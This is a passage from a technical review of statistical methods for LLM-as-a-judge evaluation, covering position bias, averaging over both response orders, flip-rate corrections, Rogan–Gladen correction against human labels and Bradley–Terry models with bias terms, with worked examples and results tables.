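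The study also gives a reason to treat pairs individually. On one preference dataset, the first model was stable in both orders on 37% of pairs, leaned towards the first slot on 30% and towards the second on 33%. Because the bias ran in opposite directions on different pairs, a single correction for the whole dataset could not remove it.

Adaptive repetition cannot help with a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, since the votes stay tied until the calls run out. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. On a set of user questions, six of them repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Averaging probabilities is more useful for these models.

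### Does averaging improve agreement with human preferences?

In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues compared judging each pair of responses in one order with judging it in both. They used 439 questions from five public datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and put the preferred response first in half of them. The prompt told the eight models to ignore the order, but all of them still had a position bias. The researchers then averaged each model's probability for the preferred response over the two orders. Accuracy and agreement below are in per cent.

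| Model | Same response in both orders | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, both averaged | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 4B | 75 | 65.6 | 69.5 | +3.8 |
| Solar Decide | 75 | 66.7 | 69.0 | +2.4 |
| Clef Flash | 81 | 64.9 | 67.2 | +2.3 |
| D1 | 87 | 75.2 | 77.3 | +2.2 |
| Clef | 86 | 75.2 | 77.0 | +1.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 90 | 77.7 | 78.9 | +1.2 |
| Perplexity Decider | 92 | 74.9 | 75.2 | +0.2 |
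| Kev 4B | 81 | 64.7 | 64.5 | −0.2 |

Seven of the eight models improved, but only Tev1's gain was large enough to rule out chance, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 7.2 points. Tev1 chose different responses in the two orders on a quarter of the questions, so by the formula above, its averaged probabilities favoured the preferred response on roughly 65% of those. The labels may understate the benefit, because some rejected responses may be as good as the preferred ones. Averaging also doubled the cost.

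The largest test, in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026), included 18 judges and 1,850 labelled pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench. Averaging probabilities across the two orders usually changed accuracy by less than one point, and the paper calls it "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". GPT-6 Astra went from 92.6% to 92.9%, and had little to gain because its two verdicts disagreed on fewer than 2% of pairs. After a correction for the number of judges tested, only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 points on 270 difficult pairs. Qwen3.6 lost 3.2 points because its second call often failed to return a valid answer.

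Their other results are more favourable. The squared error of the probabilities fell for all 18 judges, so the averages were better estimates of how likely each response was to be right. For most judges, low confidence also predicted errors better. This can help an evaluator who sends doubtful cases to a stronger judge or a person, even if accuracy barely changes. A smaller comparison also favours using both orders. *Joint Consistency* (2026) used a judge to help choose among solutions to maths problems, and its accuracy was 97.1% with both orders and 96.8% with a single order.

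Removing the effect of order and improving agreement with people are two different things, as a study of a different task shows. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open models to score one text at a time by choosing from a list of described scores. Some models chose the first option in the list too often, and others the last. The researchers compared three ways of using ten judgements per text: a balanced set of orders in which every score appeared equally often in every position, ten random orders, and one fixed order repeated ten times.

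Balancing the two orders removes the effect of position by construction. But on the two datasets with human ratings, it improved the correlation with those ratings in only 8 of 12 model-dataset combinations, mainly for strongly biased models. For GPT-OSS-20B on news summaries, the correlation rose by 0.083. The other four results were inconclusive, and balancing never did significantly worse than the fixed order. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Even where the average correlation hardly moved, changing the order altered the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

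### The objection that averaging dilutes the signal

Half a win is a fair score for a close pair, but a judge with a strong position bias also contradicts itself on pairs that aren't close. Suppose the judge would prefer c 73% of the time if position had no effect (s = 1). With a strong pull towards the first slot (k = 3), it picks c 98% of the time when c comes first and 12% when c comes second, so the averaged share is 55%. The two orders agree 13% of the time (the coverage), and c wins 88% of those agreeing verdicts. Averaging therefore understates the preference by 18 points, while discarding the contradictory verdicts overstates it by 15.

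*OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge close to this extreme, which chooses the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts when it sees the same pairs in both orders. Averaging such a judge's verdicts over both orders must give every system a win rate between 49% and 51%, however good the system is. Ignoring position can also distort an estimate of a judge's sensitivity, meaning how strongly its verdicts respond to quality. In an example from the same paper, the true sensitivity is 1, but a model without a position term gives an estimate of 0.528.

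Dilution is most damaging when an evaluator compares judges or systems with different coverage. When position bias affects all systems equally, their averaged shares all move towards 50% and their ranking may stay the same. But if the judge chooses by position more often for one system, perhaps because its responses are harder to compare, that system's lead shrinks for a reason unrelated to quality.

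*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas that experiments could disprove, rejects averaging for a related reason. It treats a reversed verdict as a sign that the judge can't resolve the comparison, and argues that "a symmetric average would erase that information". Its ranking uses only pairs with the same winner in both orders, and it reports the other pairs separately. Publishing coverage next to the averaged share would answer much of this objection, because readers could then use the second identity to calculate the share among agreeing verdicts. They would still need the individual verdicts to know which pairs the judge failed to resolve.

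## The case for correcting accuracy by a measured flip rate

Discarding contradictory pairs and averaging them both start from the judge's raw verdicts. Before either step, Wei and colleagues measure how often chance reverses the judge's verdict, then calculate what its accuracy would have been without those reversals. They published the method in August 2024 and later revised the paper, keeping the same model.

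Random flips lower the measured accuracy of a judge that is usually right, even over many pairs, because they reverse more correct verdicts than wrong ones. Suppose a judge would be right on 85 of 100 pairs, but random flipping reverses one verdict in ten. On average, the judge loses 8.5 correct verdicts and gains 1.5, so it scores 78. Flips pull every accuracy towards 50%. If they are equally common in both orders, they also shrink the gap between the judge's accuracies in the two orders, so a noisy judge with a position bias looks less biased than it is.

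### The flip model

Suppose all pairs are shown in one order, say with c first. Let X be the verdict the judge would give without randomness, coded as 1 if it picks c and 0 if it picks r. Let Z be the verdict it actually gives, coded the same way, which is the only one an evaluator sees. Z is the opposite of X with probability q, the *flip rate*.

The judge can end up picking c in two ways. Either X was 1 and chance left it alone, or X was 0 and chance flipped it:

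P(Z = 1) = (1 − q) P(X = 1) + q [1 − P(X = 1)] = (1 − 2q) P(X = 1) + q

Solving for P(X = 1) gives the *de-noised accuracy*:

P(X = 1) = [P(Z = 1) − q] / (1 − 2q)

For the judge above, the corrected accuracy is (0.78 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.85. Wei and colleagues do this calculation for each order with its own flip rate, and PB is the difference between the two results. If both orders have the same flip rate q, the q in the two numerators cancels, and PB is the observed difference divided by 1 − 2q.

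X is the judge's own settled verdict, which may differ from the right answer. The correction lowers any accuracy that is already below 50%, so it doesn't help a judge that consistently prefers the worse response. The derivation also assumes that random flipping is as likely to make a right verdict wrong as to make a wrong verdict right, which Wei and colleagues say "needs further investigation".

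### Correcting the whole outcome table

The same reasoning applies to the four outcomes of a swap pair. Take a new invented judge that leans towards the first slot. Without randomness it would pick c twice on 60% of pairs, r twice on 15% and the first slot twice on 25%, and it would never pick the second slot twice. Let q be 0.1 in both orders, and let a flip in one order have no bearing on the other. Each outcome then survives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. It changes in one particular order with probability 0.09 and in both with probability 0.01. The observed share of cc is

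0.81 × 0.60 + 0.09 × (0.25 + 0) + 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.51

The table gives the other shares. Its last column uses a wrong flip rate, for reasons that come up below.

| | Without randomness | Observed | Corrected, q = 0.10 | Corrected, q = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| rr | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| cr | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| rc | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.10 |
| PB | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

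Random flipping produces all of the rc outcomes, which make up 7% of pairs. Nearly all of them come from pairs on which the judge would otherwise have chosen the same response in both orders. The observed accuracy is 0.78 with c first and 0.58 with c second, so the observed position bias (PB) is 0.20. Correcting both accuracies for the flip rate gives 0.85 and 0.60, which restores the true PB of 0.25.

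PB needs only those two accuracies. To recover all four shares, the evaluator has to undo the flips in both orders at once. Writing O for an observed share:

P(cc) = [(1 − q)² O(cc) − q(1 − q)(O(cr) + O(rc)) + q² O(rr)] / (1 − 2q)²

In the example this is (0.4131 − 0.0306 + 0.0015)/0.64 = 0.60. The other outcomes follow the same pattern, with a weight of (1 − q)² on the outcome's own observed share, −q(1 − q) on the share of each of the two outcomes one flip away, and q² on the share of the outcome two flips away.

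Strict accuracy requires this longer formula. The one-order formula would give (0.51 − 0.10)/0.80, or 0.51, when the true value is 0.60. It fails because a flip in either order is enough to stop a pair from counting as cc, while an rr pair becomes cc only if both orders flip. Wei and colleagues nevertheless apply the one-order formula to strict accuracy when they measure length bias.

### Measuring the flip rate

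An evaluator estimates q by sending the judge the same prompt several times. Wei and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on two datasets in which human raters had chosen between two responses. One contains summaries of Reddit posts, and the other replies to people who asked a chatbot for help. They drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset, in five sets of 200. They collected 8 prompts for the summaries and 10 for the conversations from papers published in 2023 and 2024, and combining these with the three models made 54 judges. To save money, they measured each judge's flip rates on only the first 200 pairs, with five runs per order, and assumed the same rates held for the rest.

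Suppose a judge picks c in k of K runs on one pair. The chance that two of those runs, drawn at random, agree is

[k(k − 1) + (K − k)(K − k − 1)] / [K(K − 1)]

For each response pair, Wei and colleagues calculate the share of possible pairings of runs that agree. They average this share over all response pairs, subtract the average from 1 and use the result as q. For example, if four of five runs favour c, 6 of the 10 possible pairings agree, so q for that response pair alone would be 0.4.

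But this quantity is the repeat disagreement d, not the flip rate. Under their own model, two runs differ when chance flips exactly one of them:

d = 2q(1 − q)

When q is small, d is almost twice q. The invented judge has a q of 0.10 and a d of 0.18. Entering 0.18 as the flip rate gives de-noised accuracies of 0.9375 and 0.625, and therefore a PB of 0.3125 instead of the true 0.25. Inverting all four outcomes shows the mistake, because the share of rc comes out at −0.10 and a share can't be negative. This makes the full inversion a useful check even for an evaluator who only wants PB.

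The repair is to solve the equation for q:

q = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2

Since 1 − 2q equals √(1 − 2d), a d of 0.18 gives a square root of 0.8 and a q of 0.10 again. When the two orders are equally noisy, the observed PB should be divided by that square root, but the published procedure divides it by 1 − 2d. The next table shows how much this matters for judges in the experiment, with the Rafailov prompt on the Reddit summaries and d averaged over the two orders.

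| Model and temperature | d | Repaired q | Correct multiplier for PB | Multiplier with d used as q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o, 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.7 | 0.224 | 0.129 | 1.35 | 1.81 |

Wei and colleagues measured bias only at a temperature of 0.1. At that setting, the mistake inflates PB by 3% or less for the two newer models and by about 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the published values are roughly right. With a noisier judge, the same procedure would seriously distort the results.

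The repaired formula is exact only if every pair has the same flip rate. At the opposite extreme, some pairs have a fixed verdict (q = 0) and the verdict is random on the rest (q = ½). For both kinds of pair, 2q(1 − q) equals q, so the published estimator gives the average flip rate exactly, and the correction returns the accuracy on the fixed pairs. For any mixture between these extremes, the average flip rate is at least the repaired value and at most d.

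In the repeated runs on the summaries, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered GPT-4o's agreement with itself from 97% to 94% and hardly changed its strict accuracy, which went from 0.665 to 0.657. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more sensitive to temperature. Its self-agreement fell from 94% to 78% and its strict accuracy from 0.554 to 0.498. On the conversations, though, its strict accuracy rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.382, even as it became less consistent.

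The flip model predicts that raising the flip rate from its level at 0.1 to its level at 0.7 would lower GPT-3.5-turbo's strict accuracy on the summaries to about 0.47. The actual loss was about two-thirds of the predicted loss, which suggests that flips were not spread evenly over the pairs.

### Unequal flip rates and the cost of correcting

Flips can also create a position bias that isn't there. Suppose the judge's true accuracy is a in both orders, but the flip rate is q1 with c first and q2 with c second. The observed accuracies are then a + q1(1 − 2a) and a + q2(1 − 2a), and their difference is

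false PB = (q1 − q2)(1 − 2a)

With a = 0.80, q1 = 0.05 and q2 = 0.15, the judge scores 77% in one order and 71% in the other. An evaluator would report a PB of +0.06 for a judge with no position bias. This error is the best reason to measure the two flip rates separately, as Wei and colleagues do.

In the temperature tests, the largest gap between the two orders came from GPT-3.5-turbo on the conversations at temperature 0.7, where two runs agreed 90.1% of the time with c first and 85.3% with c second. For a judge with an accuracy of 65%, even that gap would produce a false position bias (PB) of less than one percentage point.

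The gaps follow a pattern, though. On the summaries, under the Rafailov prompt, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo leaned slightly towards the first slot, and both repeated their verdicts more reliably with c first at every temperature. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second slot and was more reliable with c second at four of the five temperatures. We would expect this if verdicts are most stable when position and content favour the same response. A flip rate may therefore partly reflect position bias, which the model treats as separate.

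Correction makes the estimate less precise. Dividing by 1 − 2q multiplies the standard error by 1/(1 − 2q), even when the evaluator knows q exactly. For the invented judge on 1,000 pairs, the observed PB of 0.20 has a standard error of 1.7 points, and the corrected PB of 0.25 has a standard error of 2.2 points. The ratio of PB to its standard error stays the same, so correction doesn't change how easy the bias is to detect. At a flip rate of 0.4, the corrected standard error would be five times the uncorrected one, and uncertainty about q would increase it further.

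An evaluator could avoid the correction formula by taking a majority vote over repeated runs. If each run flips independently with probability 0.1, the majority of five runs is flipped less than 1% of the time. Voting gives a nearly noise-free verdict on every pair, whereas the correction only adjusts the totals, and it doesn't require all pairs to have the same flip rate. But it takes more calls. Judging 1,000 pairs five times in each order takes 10,000 calls. Judging only 200 pairs that way to measure the flip rate, and the other 800 once in each order, takes 3,600.

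### From four outcomes to three

Wei and colleagues use the flip model to argue for a particular reading of the outcome table. They assume that four things influence a verdict (quality, position, length and chance) and that the human raters always chose the better response. For a judge that favours the first slot, they then assign a likely cause to each outcome:

- **cc**: the judge recognised the better response, or it preferred the longer one and c happened to be longer.
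- **rr**: length bias, since the judge chose the worse response in both orders.
- **cr**: position bias, since a preference for length would have led it to the same response both times.
- **rc**: a chance flip, since this judge doesn't favour the second slot.

If only chance produces rc, a correction for chance should reduce its share to zero and leave three outcomes. PB then equals the corrected share of cr. On this argument, length bias can't affect PB because it can't produce cr. By the same reasoning, any other influence on the judge is part of PB if it depends on position and doesn't affect PB otherwise. For a judge that favours the second slot, the roles of cr and rc are swapped.

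The correction's weak point is its assumption that a judge favours the same slot on every pair. If a judge favours the first slot on some pairs and the second on others, some rc outcomes are not due to chance, and a correction for chance should not remove them. The paper gives the numbers needed to test this assumption for six judges. If Wei and colleagues are right, contradictory pairs come only from position bias, which affects a share of pairs equal to |PB|, and from random flips. The expected share of contradictory pairs is then |PB|(1 − d) + (1 − |PB|)d. The actual share is twice the gap between Acc_random and strict accuracy.

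| Judge | PB | Contradictory pairs expected, % | Contradictory pairs found, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Rafailov prompt, summaries | +0.022 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, Chen prompt, summaries | −0.081 | 11 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Rafailov prompt, summaries | −0.060 | 7 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Rafailov prompt, summaries | +0.049 | 12 | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Rafailov prompt, conversations | +0.047 | 6 | 13 |
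| GPT-4o, Zeng prompt, conversations | +0.139 | 16 | 19 |

All six judges contradicted themselves more often than the argument allows, and four did so about twice as often or more. The random draw in Acc_random gives the last column a standard error of one to two points, so chance can't explain the gap for most judges. These judges picked the first slot twice on some pairs and the second slot twice on others, and flips account for only part of that.

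The reading fits better when the bias is strong. Under the Xu prompt on the conversations, GPT-3.5-turbo had a PB of 0.488 and contradicted itself on about 47% of pairs, so nearly all its contradictions favoured the first slot. (The corrected PB can slightly exceed the observed share because the correction stretches it.)

The explanation of rr is doubtful too. A judge can pick the worse response twice because it misread both, not because of length, and the human label can be questionable. In one of the paper's own examples, a teenager wrote to Reddit about a secret relationship that his school had disclosed to his parents. The human rater preferred a summary that only repeats the post's title. The rejected summary is longer and reports that the parents found out and what they heard about his girlfriend. A judge that chose it in both orders might be favouring its account of what happened rather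 than its length.

None of this affects the calculation of PB, because rr cancels in the subtraction whatever its cause. But length bias can still affect PB. A preference for length can't by itself produce contradictory verdicts, though it can prevent them. In the log-odds model from the section on agreeing verdicts, a judge with a pull of k = 1 towards the first slot has accuracies that differ by 46 points between the two orders on evenly matched pairs (s = 0). If one response is much longer and this raises s to 2, the difference falls to 22 points. So two judges with an equal pull towards the first slot can have different values of PB because one has a stronger length bias.

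Wei and colleagues conceded in the first version of their paper that they had not thoroughly investigated how accurate their metrics were, because that would have required extensive human assessment. The revised version does not mention this limitation.

### Accuracy and position bias in the 2024 experiment

The models have long been superseded, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Several judges had a strict accuracy below 0.2. The best were GPT-4o with the Rafailov prompt on the summaries, at 0.667, and GPT-4o with the Guo prompt on the conversations, at 0.618. Wei and colleagues called this level of agreement with people mediocre and concluded that precise comparisons still needed human raters. Strict accuracy is a severe measure, though, and the same two judges scored 0.737 and 0.694 on Acc_random.

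Among the judges with published figures, PB ranged from −0.291 (GPT-3.5-turbo with the Chen prompt on the summaries) to +0.488 (the same model with the Xu prompt on the conversations). Its sign depended on the combination of model and prompt. With the Guo prompt on the summaries, PB was −0.140 for GPT-4o and +0.090 for GPT-4o-mini. An evaluator therefore can't measure a prompt's bias with one model and apply the result to another model.

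Judges with a larger position bias, in either direction, had significantly lower strict accuracy. One possible explanation, suggested in the revised paper, is that a more capable judge understands the responses better and so chooses more consistently. But part of the link is arithmetic. A judge with an uncorrected PB of 0.4 contradicts itself on at least 40% of pairs, so its strict accuracy can't exceed 0.6, however well it understands the responses. The results for the five best GPT-3.5-turbo prompts on the conversations show how much the choice of measure matters.

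| Prompt | PB | Strict accuracy | Acc_random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng | +0.013 | 0.536 | 0.654 |
| Guo | +0.029 | 0.506 | 0.651 |
| Bai | +0.317 | 0.458 | 0.659 |
| Zheng | +0.368 | 0.423 | 0.594 |
| Xu | +0.488 | 0.386 | 0.622 |

Strict accuracy falls steadily as PB rises, by 15 points from top to bottom. Acc_random falls by only 3 points, and the Bai prompt has the highest value despite its strong preference for the first slot. Wei and colleagues noticed that Acc_random also narrows the differences between models, and took this as a reason to distrust it, since it chooses at random whenever the judge contradicts itself. But someone who plans to average the two orders would lose little by using the Bai prompt.

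### Correcting against human labels

The formula for de-noised accuracy is a special case of one that epidemiologists have used since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let Se be the test's *sensitivity*, the share of ill people it detects, and Sp its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. If a share p of the population tests positive, the share θ who are really ill is

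θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Setting Se and Sp both to 1 − q gives (p − q)/(1 − 2q), the formula of Wei and colleagues.

Since 2025, several papers have applied the general version to LLM judges, using human labels as the truth. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample labelled by both people and the judge. It also provides a confidence interval and a way to allocate the labelling effort so that the interval is shorter. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same estimator and its large-sample behaviour. Correcting against human labels removes the judge's consistent errors as well as its random ones, whereas repeating a prompt can reveal only the random ones.

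In pairwise judging, this version can also correct for position bias. Suppose an evaluator always shows one system's response first. The sensitivity is then A1, the probability that the judge picks the better response when it is shown first, and the specificity is A2, the same probability when the better response is shown second. The judge from the first section had an A1 of 0.75 and an A2 of 0.63. If two systems are equally good, that judge gives the one shown first a win rate of ½ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.37 = 0.56. The correction gives (0.56 + 0.63 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.63 − 1) = 0.19/0.38 = 0.50, which is the true win rate.

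The standard error grows more than before, by a factor of 1/0.38, or 2.6, even if the evaluator knows A1 and A2 exactly. The denominator, A1 + A2 − 1, also equals P(cc) − P(rr), so the correction is useless for a judge that is wrong in both orders almost as often as it is right in both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns more generally that when the denominator is small, the estimate becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply.

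The same paper points out that an evaluator can reuse a calibration set for new models only if the judge's error rates are the same for each model. This is unlikely for pairwise judges, because they make more errors on close pairs. Error rates measured on an easy match between a strong and a weak system would be too low for a match between two strong systems.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows the correction working under good conditions. GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. If it called 10% of new pairs similar, the corrected share would be 8.1%. Using one pooled error rate of 12 in 164 for both kinds of pair would give 3.1%,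 so the flip model's assumption of equal error rates can distort the estimate. The study applied its correction to 65,704 pairs, assuming both rates stayed constant across them. Its confidence intervals account for uncertainty in the two rates by resampling them along with the papers.

The correction can fail completely when there are few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended products were in a shop's catalogue. For a film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labellers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have biased their labels towards those verdicts and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

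*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a different failure, in a judge that looked for defects in customer-service agents' work. In one batch the judge reported no defects, though human reviewers confirmed 23. When p is zero, the formula can't give a positive estimate, whatever the error rates. In batches where the judge did report defects, the correction multiplied the count by roughly three to six, but nobody had measured the specificity, and the paper offers those figures only as an illustration.

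PPI++, an alternative that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen formula, avoids dividing by a small number. It starts from the average human label in the calibration set, then adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average on the new data and its average on the calibration set. Because λ is chosen to reduce the variance, it can shrink towards zero when the judge is nearly useless, leaving an estimate based on the human labels alone.

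## The case for estimating quality and bias in one statistical model

The methods so far handle one problem at a time. Swapping the order of the responses handles position bias, and repeating a prompt handles random flipping. The fourth approach uses one equation for the probability of a verdict, with a term for quality and a term for each bias, and fits all the terms together to all the verdicts.

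The equation usually starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which appeared earlier as a way of ranking texts. It is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who wrote a 1952 paper on it. Thurstone and Zermelo had studied paired comparisons in the late 1920s, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes how later authors derived the same model from several sets of assumptions.

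### The Bradley–Terry model with two bias terms

Here the strength that the model gives each response is its quality score, written θ:

log-odds(a over b) = θ(a) − θ(b)

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. These chances depend only on the difference, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them. The lower-scoring response wins most often when the scores are close, whereas the flip model gives every pair the same flip rate.

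Position bias adds a constant κ to the log-odds that the judge prefers the first response. Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in this way in 1977, for comparisons in which order matters. Their model multiplies the first competitor's odds by a fixed factor, and κ is the logarithm of that factor. The free package described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) can estimate the same kind of effect, such as a football team's home advantage, along with the effects of other variables.

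Length needs a different kind of term, because it belongs to the response and not to the slot. Let x be a response's length and c the strength of the judge's preference for length. For a pair with a in the first slot, the full equation is:

log-odds(a over b) = θ(a) − θ(b) + c[x(a) − x(b)] + κ

κ is the k of the earlier sections, the bias toward the first slot, which this model assumes is the same for every pair. The other terms together make up s, the judge's preference based on content.

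### What a joint fit gains

A joint fit can use the contradictory verdicts that the filter discards. If κ is 1, the judge picks the first slot in both orders on 53% of evenly matched pairs, but on only 26% of pairs where s is 2 or −2. A contradictory pair is therefore evidence that the two responses are close in quality, which helps to place both on the scale even though it doesn't show which is better.

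The fit also pools evidence across pairs. Each response is usually compared with several others, so a verdict on a and b affects the estimate for every response that either has been compared with, and every pair contributes to the estimate of κ. The model can also allow for differences between judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) multiplies the quality gaps by a separate number for each judge, larger for those whose verdicts follow the shared ranking more closely.

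A joint fit also avoids the dilution caused by averaging probabilities across the two orders. In an earlier example, a judge's probabilities for c were 0.90 in one order and 0.40 in the other, an average of 0.65. The corresponding log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average is log-odds of 0.90, or a probability of 0.71, which is the judge's preference with the position bias κ removed. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that under this model, averaging probabilities always shrinks a preference towards 50% when there is a position bias.

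The strongest practical argument is that the evaluator doesn't need a balanced set of swap pairs. Suppose the judge sees each of three pairs in one order only, and enough verdicts show these log-odds for the response in the first slot:

- a first, against b: 1.5
- b first, against c: 1.5
- a first, against c: 2.5

Without position bias, the first two gaps would add up to the third. They add up to 3.0, which is 0.5 too much. That excess is κ, because the sum contains κ twice and the third figure contains it once. Cai and colleagues prove a general rule about closed loops of comparisons, in which each step counts as +1 or −1 according to which item came first. If comparisons connect all the items and at least one loop has a nonzero total, the data identify κ, meaning that enough verdicts would determine it. A swap pair is the shortest such loop.

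The rule also shows which designs fail. If an evaluator always puts a new system first and compares it with several rivals that are never compared with one another, the comparisons form no loops. The new system's quality and the advantage of the first slot then appear only as a sum, so more verdicts cannot separate them.

### Estimating position bias alongside human labels

*BayesJudge* (October 2026) applies the order term to a stream of comparisons labelled by both people and LLM judges. It gives each pair a number θ for how far response A is ahead of response B, and a number τ for how close the pair is to a tie. The chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B are proportional to e^θ, e^τ and e^(−θ). Each pair has its own θ, so having a response in common does not link the estimates for two pairs.

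A judge's position bias β raises θ when A comes first and lowers it when A comes second. The tie term cancels from the log-odds of A against B, which are:

A first: 2θ + 2β

A second: 2θ − 2β

The sum of the two is 4θ and the difference is 4β. A single pair gives two verdicts rather than two probabilities, so β has to be estimated from many pairs.

Human raters get a different correction. For each rater, the method keeps a three-by-three table of how often that person answers A, tie or B when the underlying verdict is A, tie or B. It starts by assuming that raters usually report the underlying verdict, then updates everything as each pair arrives:

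1. It holds 300 guesses at the judges' position biases. Under each guess, it finds the θ and τ that best explain the new labels.
2. It gives more weight to the guesses that explain the labels well, and combines their verdicts into one set of probabilities for A, tie and B.
3. It treats the most probable verdict as true and adds each rater's label to the matching row of that rater's table.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the weak ones.

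In a simulation with 800 training pairs, the method estimated a bias β of 0.01 for a judge that had none, and 1.40 for a judge whose true β was 2.0. A β of 2.0 multiplies the odds for the first slot by 55 and a β of 1.40 by only 16, though the paper calls the recovery accurate. The shortfall may come from the shortcuts in the updating, or from a starting assumption about θ that implied smaller gaps in quality than the simulation contained.

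The estimates on real summaries are easier to check. The ratio of the two kinds of contradictory verdicts, written earlier as e^(2k), is e^(4β) here, so a quarter of its logarithm estimates β.

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | β from the two counts | β from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
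| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −1.67 | −2.35 |

For the first two judges, the full model gives almost the same answer as the counts. For Claude-Haiku-4.5, the short formula is unreliable because it depends on a single pair. Two counts are usually enough for an evaluator who only wants to know the position bias.

The full model is more useful for combining LLM judges with human raters, though the results are mixed. Three experts and five crowdworkers had labelled the summaries, and the model was tested on predicting the labels of a rater left out of the data. With human labels alone, its accuracy was 43.7% for experts and 68.9% for crowdworkers. With GPT-4o-mini's verdicts added, it was 65.3% for experts and 42.3% for crowdworkers, because the verdicts moved the model's estimate of the true verdict away from the crowdworkers, who were the majority, and towards the experts. The meaning of the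 estimated quality score therefore depends on who supplies the labels. On MT-Bench, the method correctly predicted 71.3% of left-out labels, against 67.2% for the best rival, a difference of about five labels out of 120.

Its stated uncertainty somewhat predicts disagreement among the eight raters. They disagreed about twice as much on the fifth of summary pairs with the least certain verdicts as on the fifth with the most certain ones. But the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and rater disagreement over all pairs was only 0.40.

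### From many judges to a human ranking

Cai and colleagues published their method in September 2026. It ranks chatbots, so each score belongs to a chatbot and not to a single response. It works in four stages:

1. For each judge, estimate a score for every chatbot and one position term, using the Bradley–Terry equation with an order effect.
2. Combine the judges' scores into a consensus ranking, a weight for how closely each judge follows it, and a small number of patterns along which the judges disagree.
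3. Use human votes to stretch or shrink the consensus until it fits them. In the simplest version, this means estimating one number instead of a separate human score for each chatbot.
4. Choose how far to trust the judges. A weight λ of zero uses human votes alone, and an infinite λ keeps the judges' ranking fixed. The method picks the value that should best predict a human vote left out of the fit.

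The third stage needs far fewer human votes if human preferences are a stretched copy of the consensus. With N chatbots and n human votes, the expected excess error in predicting votes is then about 1/(2n), compared with (N − 1)/(2n) from human votes alone. For 20 chatbots, that is a nineteenfold reduction. The method adjusts λ because, if the consensus is partly wrong, the resulting error stays the same however many votes are collected, and human votes alone eventually do better.

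In simulations with ten chatbots and four judges, one item in each pair came first 75% of the time. With 20,000 judge verdicts, the typical error in the position terms was 0.04, compared with 0.68 for methods that ignored order. With 200 human votes or fewer, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.98 with the true ranking (1 means identical), compared with 0.75 for a ranking based on human votes alone.

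The real data were 410,000 judgements by 21 judges on three collections of human preferences. When Cai and colleagues kept only 5% of the swapped copies, methods that did not account for order got much worse at predicting human votes, while the performance of their own method hardly changed. Their method also stayed stable when they added eight artificial judges that picked the first slot 90% of the time.

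On Chatbot Arena, the new method produced good rankings from small numbers of human votes. With so few votes, a fit to the votes alone sometimes has no solution. For example, when one chatbot has won every comparison, its score grows without limit. From 800 votes upwards, the human-only fit always worked, and a simpler two-stage method that adjusts the judges' consensus to that fit came within 0.013 of the new method's Kendall correlation. With the largest number of votes, the two-stage method did slightly better.

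On non-English prompts, a statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that human preferences were a rescaled copy of the overall consensus, and it did so in every usable split of the data. The test no longer rejected this hypothesis when the researchers refitted the consensus on those prompts alone.

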